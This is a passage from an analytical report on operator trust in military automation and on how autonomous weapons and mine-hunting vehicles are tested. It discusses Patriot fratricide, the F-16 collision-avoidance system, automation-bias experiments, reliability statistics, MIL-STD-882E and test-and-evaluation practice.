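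All this suggests that the Army was more guilty of over-trust than the crews. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute to decide, a poor picture of the airspace and no reply from the aircraft. A more sceptical crew might also have fired, because waiting could have been fatal if the target had been a missile. The Army had years to tell its crews about the errors it had found in tests. Hawley had warned about many of these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, and a member of the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

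#### From too much trust to too little

After the loss of the F-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot "out of the fight". By luck, no more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm this under-reliance might have done.

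The Army also changed its training so that crews practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question how the system had classified a target. But by 2017 the courses were not much longer, and soldiers still left operating roles before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes kept happening in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley had come to doubt that any amount of training could make people reliable supervisors of such a system, because they have to stay alert for hours when nothing happens and then intervene within seconds.

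### How F-16 pilots came to accept a machine

The Air Force had more success with its automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. Pilots can switch the system off, so it saves lives only if they are willing to leave it on.

Earlier systems only gave warnings. They raised too many false alarms, and a warning is useless to a pilot who has blacked out. The engineers of the automatic system ranked its aims in an unusual order: first do no harm, then avoid interfering with the mission, and only then prevent a collision. To find out what pilots would consider interference, the engineers asked them to fly towards terrain, pull up when they felt they had to, and rate their anxiety. The tests gave a limit, in seconds, for when the system could act. If it waited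 at least until a pilot would normally have acted, pilots would not consider it a nuisance.

In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who knew the system well. The most important reason they trusted it was that it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, the familiar way it pulled up, and a pair of arrowheads on the display that moved towards each other as the danger grew, which helped them anticipate what it would do. The tests had given them reason for confidence, as Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure.

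Operational pilots also seem to have judged the system on practical grounds. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) found that, among 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, those who considered the system more useful were much more likely to use it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

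Niedober et al. (2014) concluded from a case study of the system's development that engineers had designed and tested it in a way that promoted calibrated trust. This is plausible, because the pilots' trust and the system's reliability were both high. However, the interviews with test pilots explored why they trusted a system that worked, so the interviews could not show whether the pilots would have noticed a drop in reliability and relied on the system less.

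Pilots could also trust the system too much. The engineers expected it to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past, so a pilot who believes it will always work is wrong. Lyons and colleagues worry that such a pilot might fly more aggressively, and that the arrowheads could make it easier to fly dangerously close to the ground. A questionnaire might not show this change, since the pilot would just report high trust. Researchers could find it by using flight recordings to compare how low pilots flew before and after they got the system.

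The lessons may not transfer easily to weapons. The collision-avoidance system acts only when the pilot is seconds from death, so the pilot loses almost nothing by accepting its help. If a targeting system is wrong, someone other than the operator may die, and the operator may never learn of the error.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

Most experiments on automation bias have been small and confined to the United States. Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger one, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the US, China, Russia and Australia. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly or fully obscured aircraft.

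In most rounds, people then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion came from a human analyst or an AI, which the researchers described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers also randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with a score that combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. After adjustment for other differences, people with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of switching. The chance was 25 percent for those with somewhat higher scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge become overconfident.

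If this is right, a short course on AI could make some operators worse, by teaching them enough to feel comfortable with it but not enough to recognise its mistakes. But the evidence calls for caution, because the curve is shallow and its upper end depends on the few people (25 of 9,016) who answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The main measure also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so someone who switches more often may be over-relying on the AI or making good use of it.

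In a smaller analysis in the paper, the researchers addressed this problem by checking whether people changed their answers for better or worse. Among people who had done poorly during practice, changes after AI advice were right only about half the time for those who knew little about AI, but nearly 70 percent of the time for those who knew a lot. This is better evidence that knowledge improves calibration, but it is still a correlation. The researchers did not teach anyone about AI, and people who know more may differ in other ways.

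The participants were members of the public, not soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little, because identifying aircraft is a fairly junior task and they see no reason to expect soldiers to do it differently. This argument seems hasty, because a Patriot crew has months of training, a chain of command and the fear of being killed, all of which could change how it responds to advice.

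### Uncrewed wingmen and AI agents

The US Air Force is testing uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, to fly alongside piloted fighters. In July 2026, Kendall said pilots would come to trust them through simulations and exercises, because "you have to accumulate a basis for trust over time" (Stassis, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, 2026). This is sensible advice from an experienced official, but it doesn't measure whether pilots trust the aircraft to the right degree.

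A pilot flying with several uncrewed aircraft may lose trust in them all if one performs badly, which researchers call the pull-down effect. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes it as a risk for drone swarms. To judge whether to trust the others, pilots need to know why a drone failed. If it has a damaged camera, the pilot should keep relying on the others, but if it has a software fault, the others probably share it and the pilot is right to be wary of them too.

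The Air Force also plans to use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with them will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort could easily turn into over-reliance. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99 percent of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, the chance that it gets the whole task right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. An officer who had watched the agent do single steps well might expect much better.

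Companies often present a lack of trust as the main obstacle. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes counter-drone weapons, said at an Air Force conference in September 2026 that trust was crucial when crews had only seconds to respond to a mass of drones. He wants people to supervise AI closely at first and eventually to start the process and then step outside it. He was confident because the weapons would destroy their targets cheaply, cause little other damage and save scarce interceptors. But Patriot's interceptors were also effective. The crews' problem was that the system had misidentified what was in the air, and an effective weapon makes that kind of mistake worse.

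### Do explanations, training and exposure help?

The evidence that explanations improve calibration is weak. In a 2021 non-military study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The arrowheads in the F-16 are more promising. They show when the system is about to act without giving a reason, so a pilot can compare the prediction with the view outside.

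A reassuring description can also raise trust in a system without making that trust better match the system's reliability. In the experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people were slightly more likely to follow an AI described as extensively tested, even though it was no more accurate than the other AI, because the researchers chose at random which suggestions would be correct. The description also had little influence on people who already distrusted AI. An armed force that simply tells its crews that a system has passed its tests may therefore raise trust mainly among those who already trust AI.

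**Exposure** works better, but not reliably. Drivers in *Designer Driving* (Kazi et al.) used adaptive cruise control that always worked, worked half the time or never worked. Trust rose over time with the reliable version, and reliability influenced drivers' ratings, but their trust still did not match how well the system worked. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that trust in a simulated self-driving car grew during the first interactions, fell after a malfunction and then recovered. Recovery is reasonable if the fault was rare, but could be dangerous if the conditions that caused it are likely to return.

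Experience can mislead operators mainly because failures are rare. If a system makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 uses, an operator who uses it 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing one. Each success makes the operator more confident and perhaps less watchful. Similarly, Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged the Army to rely on the system's automatic mode afterwards. There had been reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses to make the danger obvious.

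**Training** can make up for this by showing operators failures they would otherwise rarely see. Hawley recommends giving crews "tough cases" to teach them when to trust the system and when to check it. This is probably the best of the three approaches, but the evidence for it is mostly general research on expertise and what went wrong without it. Patriot's later record suggests that adding a few difficult scenarios to an old course is not enough. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* attributes the problem to technical design and organisations as well as users. This fits Patriot well, since better-trained crews would still have had an all-or-nothing automatic mode and commanders who told them to fire early.

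An armed force could test whether its training works by giving crews realistic exercises that include wrong recommendations, and counting how many right and wrong ones they accept before and after the course. If crews accept more of both, the course has only made them more trusting. If they accept fewer of the wrong recommendations and about as many of the right ones, their trust has become better calibrated. The exercises would have to include mistakes that the crews had not seen in training, since an enemy will look for those.

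## How much testing does it take to show reliability?

A crew can match its trust to a system's reliability only if someone has measured that reliability, which usually takes more trials than people expect. Engineers treat reliability as the probability that a system will work for a stated time under stated conditions. Without those details, "95 percent reliable" could describe a mine-hunting vehicle that completes 95 percent of its two-hour searches in calm water, or a much better one that does the same in a storm.

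### Mean time between failures

For equipment that crews repair and use again, testers divide the total hours of operation by the number of failures. The result is the mean time between failures (MTBF). If failures happen at random and at a constant rate, the probability of completing a mission of length *t* without one is

R(t) = exp(−t / MTBF).

*Reliability Test Planning*, older guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), gives the example of a howitzer with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 62.5 hours and an 18-hour mission. Its reliability is exp(−18/62.5), or 0.75, so it will break down on a quarter of such missions. Nearly two-thirds of these howitzers would fail before reaching 62.5 hours, because the chance of lasting that long is exp(−1), or 0.37. People often assume, wrongly, that a machine will run for about as long as its MTBF.

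The guidance itself seems to overlook that an MTBF describes the rate of failure across all the bombs. It calculates that a bomb needs an MTBF of about 200 hours to have a 99 percent chance of surviving a two-hour flight, and calls this requirement unreasonable because no bomb will fly for more than 50 hours. But an MTBF of 200 hours could mean one failure among 100 bombs that each fly for two hours. The requirement is excessive only if the mission doesn't need 99 percent reliability.

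A constant failure rate means that a machine with 100 hours of use is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. This is roughly true of some electronics, but not of batteries, worn tracks or badly assembled new machines. The rate also depends on where the machine is working, so a Carnegie Mellon report, *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability*, added operating conditions to the calculation. If a vehicle has an MTBF of 50 hours in calm water and 5 hours in surf, it will complete 92 percent of four-hour searches in calm water but only 45 percent in surf. An average of the two MTBFs would mislead a commander planning for either condition.

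### How many clean trials are enough?

It is often easier to count successes than hours. Suppose that a vehicle has reliability R and that its trials are independent of each other. The chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is Rⁿ. Testers want a clean record to be unlikely if the vehicle falls short of the requirement, since otherwise the record could easily be luck. For a confidence level C, they therefore need

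Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(R) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

To show 90 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence, testers need at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.9) = 28.4 trials, which rounds up to 29. The 95 percent confidence means that a vehicle whose true reliability was below 90 percent would pass all 29 trials less than 5 percent of the time.

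| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials if none may fail | Trials if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the number of failure-free trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the acceptable failure rate. Making that rate ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as many trials.

Allowing one failure raises the count by more than half, because a poor vehicle now has more ways to pass. The condition becomes

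Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C.

Testers have to decide in advance how many failures to allow. If they plan 29 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 46, they have given the vehicle two chances to pass, and a vehicle with exactly 90 percent reliability would pass about 7 percent of the time. If they stop at 29 with one failure, they have shown a reliability of only about 85 percent.

Good equipment can also fail a strict test. A vehicle with a true reliability of 95 percent exceeds a 90 percent requirement, but it has only a 23 percent chance of completing 29 trials without a failure. Testers call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. According to SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of a British defence manual, eliminating both risks would require an infinitely long test.

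In one of DOT&E's examples, a test that allows one failure takes 7,780 miles and has a 58 percent chance of rejecting a good system. Allowing five failures reduces that risk to 32 percent but takes 18,550 miles. Using Bayesian methods to include evidence from earlier trials shortens the one-failure test to 2,940 miles and reduces the risk to 5 percent. This saving depends on how relevant the earlier evidence is, and DOT&E warns against pooling results from different tests and averaging them.

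Real tests are often short. In 2025 the drone maker Shield AI announced that its V-BAT had met every key requirement in four days of flights from a US Coast Guard ship (ASDNews, *Shield AI's New V-BAT Passes Operational Evaluation with USC*, 2025). Even if the drone had flown around the clock without a failure, those 96 hours would show only that its MTBF was at least about 32 hours, at 95 percent confidence. The Coast Guard may well have had other evidence, but the four days alone could not show much about rare failures.

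Expensive weapons may be tested even fewer times. FlightGlobal reported that a new US anti-radar missile succeeded in one of three tests in fiscal 2025. At 90 percent confidence, that result is compatible with any reliability from about 2 to 86 percent.

### Why the sums are weaker for learned software

These formulas treat each trial as a random draw from the missions to come. That is a fair approximation for fuses from one production line, which tend to fail for the same reasons on a test range as in battle. Software trained on examples fits the approximation poorly because its errors depend heavily on what it encounters.

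Suppose that a tenth of a navy's searches are over mud, so testers run 3 of their 29 trials there, and the vehicle passes all 29. The testers can claim 90 percent reliability for the navy's usual mixture of searches. But a commander about to land in a muddy estuary needs the figure for mud alone, and three successes support a claim of only 37 percent (the cube root of 0.05).

The testers could run 29 trials in every combination of conditions, but five types of seabed, four depths, three sea states and three types of mine make 180 combinations. Showing just 90 percent reliability in each would take 5,220 trials. The Pentagon's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises those who test such systems during development, estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations. Simulations can cover many more of them than sea trials can, but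 the results are useful only if the simulated water resembles the real water.

Repeating a trial doesn't solve this problem. Software that recognises a dummy mine in one sonar image will usually recognise it in an almost identical image, so 299 passes over the same mine on a calm afternoon may provide little more evidence than one. Testers also may not know which differences matter, as with the dummy mines that all had smooth casings.

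#### Limiting the claim

An **operational design domain**, the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, makes testing more manageable. According to *Measuring Reliability*, part of the training tool made with Dstl, British project teams should set their reliability thresholds within this domain and may need much higher thresholds for combat than for training. If the navy limits its vehicle to sandy seabeds less than 30 metres deep, it needs far fewer trials to support a strong claim of reliability. But the crew or the vehicle must then be able to detect when the seabed has changed to mud.

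Commanders also have good reasons to use a system beyond its intended limits. DoD notes that the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was designed for fixed targets such as buildings, but aircrews learned to hit moving vehicles with it. An autonomous system may have no crew to adapt in this way, so evidence from its original domain is a poor guide to how it would perform in the new role.

#### Enemies and updates

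As Danks warned, an enemy will also look for the conditions in which a system fails. In June 2025, two prototype loitering munitions failed quickly in Alaska when the US Army's test range jammed GPS and transmitted false positions, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Alaska Trial Exposes GPS Jamming Vulnerabilities in U.S. Attack Drone Programs* (2025). A thousand successful flights with a clear GPS signal would not have ruled this out. Testers therefore need to report results from hostile trials separately, since a good average could hide them.

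Test results from one version of a system may also not apply to another. The US Navy planned to base a production decision for its MQ-25 drone partly on flights by a prototype that Boeing owned and operated. DOT&E judged this evidence inadequate, partly because the prototype's fuel system, communications, internal structure and ground station differed from those of the production drone. A software update can change a system's behaviour just as much without changing its appearance, as the invented ambulance case illustrated.

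Some military software may change every week or even every day. If a team can run ten trials a day, 299 trials take a month, so a weekly update would arrive long before the team finished testing the previous version. The team could repeat only the trials that the update seems likely to affect, which works well when engineers have changed one isolated part of the code. But retraining an image recogniser to find one kind of mine may make it worse at finding another. For a system that keeps learning in the field, DoD describes test results as only a "snapshot".

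A Pentagon manual on operational testing (DoD, 2024) is meant to address some of these problems. Testers must keep a set of data that the developers have never seen, and programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. But the manual excludes the most adaptable systems, those that use generative AI or reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error), because test procedures for them were not mature.

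### How often do military robots fail?

The best-known reliability figures for ground robots are more than twenty years old. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of 15 models in military or search-and-rescue work. One study covered the robots that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center, and another followed 13 robots over two years of regular use.

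The closely related *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) found a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. If the failure rate was constant, a robot would have completed a four-hour mission 51 to 82 percent of the time. The most common physical failures were in the control system and the effectors, the parts such as tracks and arms that act on the surroundings. Designers had often built and tested the robots for a narrow range of conditions. Operators also contributed to failures, more often by making mistakes in carrying out the right plan than by choosing the wrong one.

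Some military trials at the time went even worse. *Ground drones falling apart* (2003) described a 30-pound US robot, intended to detect chemical and biological weapons, that had an 80 percent failure rate. Cold and rain stopped it, and its batteries lasted 90 minutes. Armies have since replaced these machines, so the figures are out of date. They also mostly cover equipment breakdowns, so they can't be used to estimate how often a modern drone would choose the wrong target.

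One of the few recent public figures is for a US Navy drone boat that tows equipment to set off mines. Military Times' *The US has counter mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026) reports that the boat's operational availability, the share of time it was ready for use, was 29 percent in a 2022 assessment, well below the Navy's minimum. If each boat's readiness were independent of the others', a commander would need nine boats to have a 95 percent chance that at least one was ready.

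The Navy declared the boat operational in July 2022, the month after DOT&E submitted its classified test report. According to DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)*, the boat was unsuitable for operations because of low reliability and availability. DOT&E had not changed that verdict in its 2025 report. In June 2025, the Navy secretary nevertheless certified that ships carrying the boat as part of a mine-clearing package could replace older minehunters in the Middle East. According to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, the Navy ran no operational tests of those ships with the package that fiscal year.

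More time does not necessarily fix such problems. According to Inside Defense, DOT&E's director told Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, that there was "no statistical evidence" that an earlier Navy minehunting system was becoming more reliable. Its reliability seemed to have stopped improving almost a decade before.

Public figures may become even scarcer. The Pentagon removed 90 of the 173 programmes on DOT&E's oversight list after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered changes to the office in May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some were removed for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or merger, but officials had decided that others no longer needed oversight.

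### How severity changes the demand

An error that costs a navy one cheap vehicle needs less scrutiny than one that could kill a landing party. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, applies this idea to software. It doesn't set a number of trials. According to a passage quoted by LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, engineers cannot estimate software reliability the way they estimate hardware reliability, and instead consider how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has over it.

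Engineers first place a particular hazard, such as a warhead exploding too early, in one of four severity categories, from negligible to catastrophic. They then place the software in one of five control categories. Together, the two categories give a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

| Control category | What the software does | Index if a failure could kill |
|---|---|---|
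| Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no planned way to detect a fault and intervene in time | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but an operator or independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands, but several independent safeguards cover the hazard | 2 |
| Influential | Supplies safety information that an operator uses to make decisions | 3 |
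| No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 |

For index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. Index 2 requires the same work except for the code analysis, according to a briefing published by NDIA, a US defence industry association. If engineers do not complete the required work, the project must record the remaining risk.

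"Autonomous" has a different meaning here than in Directive 3000.09. Software is autonomous if no one and nothing else can prevent an accident in time, regardless of who selected the target. A drone that attacks only a tank chosen by its operator could still have autonomous software in this sense, if the code that arms its warhead has no independent safeguard.

The standard also has a scale for how likely an accident is, and tests alone cannot show that a system belongs at the safer end. According to another briefing published by NDIA, "improbable" generally means a probability below one in a million. Showing this by testing would take about 3 million clean trials. Some engineers avoid the problem by assuming that the software will always fail and checking whether the other safeguards would still prevent an accident. This seems a sensible approach to a target recogniser, provided that the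 other safeguards don't depend on the same camera or software.

Learned software fits the rest of the scheme less well. Index 1 mainly adds an analysis of the code. This is the strictest requirement, but it may provide little evidence about learned components, where evidence is most needed. An image recogniser's code shows very little about which vehicles it will mistake for tanks. That depends on patterns the recogniser picked up from its training data, and DoD's guidebook says these may be impossible to evaluate directly.

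### Do cheap drones need less reliability?

In October 2026 Hegseth sought $50 billion to expand production of autonomous and robotic systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). Advocates of cheap, expendable drones argue that a force can accept more failures if it has plenty of replacements.

When failure means only a missed target, cheap and less reliable drones can be the better buy. Suppose a $2,000 drone destroys its target 60 percent of the time and a $100,000 drone does so 95 percent of the time. The cheap drone costs about $3,300 per success and the expensive one about $105,000. Four cheap drones cost $8,000 and have a 97 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Nobody is on board, so a crash need not kill anyone. Even the loss of a large drone can be mainly a financial matter. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard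 landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) reports that when a US Reaper lost power over the region, its remote crew flew it for almost ten minutes before a forced landing, and American forces later destroyed it.

However, the 97 percent figure holds only if the drones fail independently. Four drones with the same software may all fail for the same reason, such as the jamming in the Alaska trial. In the worst case, if one drone fails they all do, and the chance of success stays at 60 percent however many the army launches. The low price is also irrelevant if people depend on the result, because many could die if a $2,000 drone fails to intercept a missile or a cheap vehicle misses a mine.

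**Attacks on the wrong target** are different, because replacements make them more frequent. If each launch has a 1 percent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, an army should expect about 100 such attacks in 10,000 launches. Launching four drones at every target instead of one roughly quadruples the danger to civilians. A larger fleet therefore needs a lower error rate per drone to keep the total harm the same. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers assess each hazard separately, so they might rate a drone crash in an empty field as negligible and an attack on a bus by the same drone as catastrophic. Hales (2023), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E*, described efforts to connect the standard with the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm.

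The think tank CNAS (2025) argues more narrowly that the Pentagon should adapt its safety rules for tests because uncrewed systems pose a different risk to life. This is reasonable on a closed range, where a crash may destroy only the drone. It doesn't follow that soldiers or civilians should accept a higher risk once the drone is in use.

Expendability is a good reason to make drones more cautious. If a drone can't tell whether it has found a tank or a tractor, an army with plenty of replacements can accept an aborted attack. Suppose a stricter setting reduced the drone's success rate from 60 to 50 percent, but cut attacks on the wrong target from 1 in 100 launches to 1 in 1,000. The cost per success would rise only from about $3,300 to $4,000.

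Low prices also make large tests more affordable. To show with 95 percent confidence that a drone attacks the wrong target less than once in 10,000 launches, testers would need 29,956 trials without such an error. Even if every trial destroyed a $2,000 drone, the drones would cost about $60 million, or roughly 0.1 percent of the money Hegseth requested. Testers could spend much less by flying the drones without warheads and reusing them. It would be harder to make the trials varied and realistic enough for the result to hold in war.

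## How are autonomous systems tested before use?

Trials at sea are slow and expensive, so testers try to find most of a mine-hunting vehicle's faults before it enters the water. They check the data that trained its software, then test the software by itself, in simulation and on the vehicle's computer. They then take the vehicle to a test range and finally hand it to the sailors who would use it.

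Engineers call this work testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes the four. A test checks one function against a pass mark, while an evaluation combines many tests and some trial use into an overall judgement. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks it against what the user needs. A mine-hunting vehicle could find every type of mine in its specification and still fail validation, because the landing force also needs to know which patches of seabed it did not search.

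In the United States, developmental tests help a programme find and fix faults. Independent military organisations run operational tests to find out whether ordinary troops could use the system in combat. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing, in force since December 2024, sets requirements for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, while its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) only gives advice. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) likewise describe manuals as setting requirements and guidebooks as supplying the detail.

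The guidebook covers systems that act physically, not software that only advises people, so it would exclude the targeting program Maven. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), has a broader scope.

### The data and the model

The vehicle's image recognition model learns what a mine looks like from labelled sonar images, so faults in the images cause faults in the vehicle. The DoD manual divides the images into four sets. Developers train the model on the first set and tune it on the second, which comes from the same population. They share the third with the testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers withhold the fourth set from the developers. It must share no examples with the other sets, and it should include unfamiliar conditions and some faulty inputs.

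A secret test set can still be too easy. Suppose the vehicle records 50 images of a dummy mine, of which 40 go to the developers and 10 to the testers. No image appears in both sets, but the recogniser has been trained on the same mine. Testers would do better to keep all images of some mines and some stretches of seabed out of the training data. Even then, they could miss a flaw that every set shares.

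Next, the manual calls for testers to measure the trained model's accuracy (the share of all its answers that are right), precision (the share of reported mines that really are mines) and recall (the share of real mines that it reports). These measures can differ widely. Suppose the test images show 20 mines and 980 rocks, and the model correctly reports 19 of the mines but also reports 98 of the rocks as mines. Its accuracy is about 90 percent and its recall is 95 percent, but its precision is only 16 percent, because 98 of its 117 reports are rocks. A program that called everything a rock would be 98 percent accurate but would find no mines.

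Testers can't run enough trials in all 180 combinations of seabed, depth, sea state and mine, so they choose the combinations most likely to reveal faults. Twenty well-chosen trials can include every *pair* of conditions at least once, such as mud with each depth and mud with each type of mine. These trials would expose a recogniser that fails on one type of mine in mud. They could miss one that fails only over mud in deep, rough water, and a single trial of each pair reveals little about how often a failure happens.

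The manual also mentions fuzz testing, in which testers feed random and unexpected inputs to the software, and differential testing, in which they compare similar programs and treat any disagreement as a possible fault. Training involves chance, so training on the same images can produce a somewhat different model each time, and test results apply only to the trained version that was tested.

All these tests cover only the recogniser. Even a perfect recogniser will miss a mine if navigation drift keeps the vehicle from passing over it.

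### Simulation and hardware

A simulator lets testers run thousands of searches, including some too rare or dangerous to stage at sea. They can measure how much of a lane the vehicle covers and see how it reacts to a strong current or a sonar failure halfway through. The manual favours mixing live elements (real people using real equipment), virtual elements (real people operating simulated equipment) and constructive elements (simulated people and equipment). For example, a sailor at a real control station could supervise one real vehicle and five simulated ones.

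Testers have to validate the simulator by running some of the same searches at sea. If simulated mud returns a cleaner echo than real mud, 10,000 runs will give a precise but wrong estimate of the share of mines the vehicle finds. If the vehicle finds 96 percent of the mines in simulation and 80 percent in the matching sea trials, nobody should rely on the simulator's other results until they know why.

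In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers connect the vehicle's real computer, and often its real sensors, to a simulated sea. The tests show whether the software runs fast enough and copes when a component fails. Dstl notes that a correct decision is useless to an autonomous car if it comes three seconds after the car has hit a tree. In three seconds, the mine-hunting vehicle would travel 6 metres at its speed of 2 metres a second.

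The vehicle's computer may also store numbers less precisely than the large computers that trained the model, which can change the model's output. Dstl therefore recommends running most of the tests on the operational hardware if possible. It also warns that the results apply only to the combination of algorithm, data and hardware tested, so changing any of them means testing again. These tests can still miss problems that the simulation leaves out, such as weed on the sonar or a leaking seal.

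### Trials on a range

On a range, testers have the complete vehicle search real water for dummy mines in known positions. They can measure its detection rate, the accuracy of its chart and how often it breaks down. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording what the software perceived and decided as well as what the vehicle did. If the vehicle misses a mine, testers need this record to tell whether the software detected the mine but classified it as a rock, or never detected it.

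Trials on a range poorly reproduce an enemy's behaviour, so the guidebook recommends adversarial testing, and the manual requires attempts to deceive the AI, corrupt its data or extract information from it. For the vehicle, testers might wrap mines in netting or scatter decoys. But they can only try the tricks they think of, and the range's safety rules will forbid some of those. There are also nearly always too few trials to reveal rare failures.

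The guidebook advises repeating this sequence in cycles, so after a failure at sea, the engineers would return to the training images and the simulator. One reason is that the requirements are often faulty. According to the guidebook, they can be too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or impossible to test. For example, a navy may discover only during range trials that no one had specified how the vehicle should respond to a fishing net.

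### Tests with real crews

Suppose the vehicle reports 95 percent of the mines it passes, and a sailor then decides whether to keep each report. If the sailor keeps 90 percent of the real mines, the vehicle and sailor together find 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 percent. The sailor may also reject most of the false reports caused by rocks, which could save the landing force hours. Testers who measured only the vehicle would miss both effects.

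*Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024), by David Helmer, Michael Boardman and colleagues, argues that testers should treat the people who use an AI system as one of its components, and involve them throughout the system's life instead of only at the end. The paper also notes that involving people limits how much testing is practical, because they cannot run thousands of tests overnight as a computer can.

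The DoD manual partly addresses this. Operational testers must consider workload, the instructions crews receive, and how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it operates outside its expected limits. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. These are good measures of whether a crew could calibrate its trust.

The manual also lists a less helpful item for testers to evaluate, "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". This measure is useful only if testers compare the crew's confidence with the vehicle's actual results, because a crew that completely trusted a bad vehicle would still score well.

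Crews in a test know that someone is watching and have usually just finished training, so they may be more alert than a tired crew in the third month of a deployment. If every search in the test contains mines, the crews also never experience the long runs of empty seabed that make people stop looking.

### After the vehicle enters service

Under the manual, testing continues once a system is in use. Programmes need a plan to monitor the system, and testers must make it possible to detect data drift, which occurs when inputs no longer resemble those used to train and test the model. Testers must also support ways to limit the damage, such as automatic alerts, automatic disengagement or a return to an earlier version of the software.

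Drift is fairly easy to measure. A program can compare this week's sonar images with the training images and raise an alarm if they are much darker or noisier. It is harder to measure whether the vehicle is still finding mines, because nobody knows how many it missed. A navy might discover a missed mine only when a boat hits it. It could hide a few dummy mines where the vehicle is working to see whether it finds them, but a force at war may not have time for this.

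*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty more generally. Some researchers argue that not enough can be proved about a complex system at the design stage, so some checks have to happen while it runs. But those checks need an oracle, a way of knowing the right answer, and designing one is an unsolved problem. For a mine-hunting vehicle, a reliable oracle would have to identify mines better than the vehicle does.

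### Putting the evidence together

By this point the navy has spreadsheets of recall rates, simulator logs, range reports and notes on crew fatigue. An assurance case organises this evidence into an argument that a decision-maker can examine. Assurance cases predate modern AI, but learned software has made them more important.

Traditional safety standards give each function a safety level and list the measures that engineers must take at that level. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain why this works badly for machine learning. The strictest level allows a failure in only one of every 10,000 to 100,000 uses. Common image classifiers fail in one of every 10 to 1,000 uses, even after engineers have taken most of the measures they know. The standards also don't state the argument for why their measures make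 a system safe. That argument rests on assumptions that don't hold for autonomous systems, for example that safety functions are simple.

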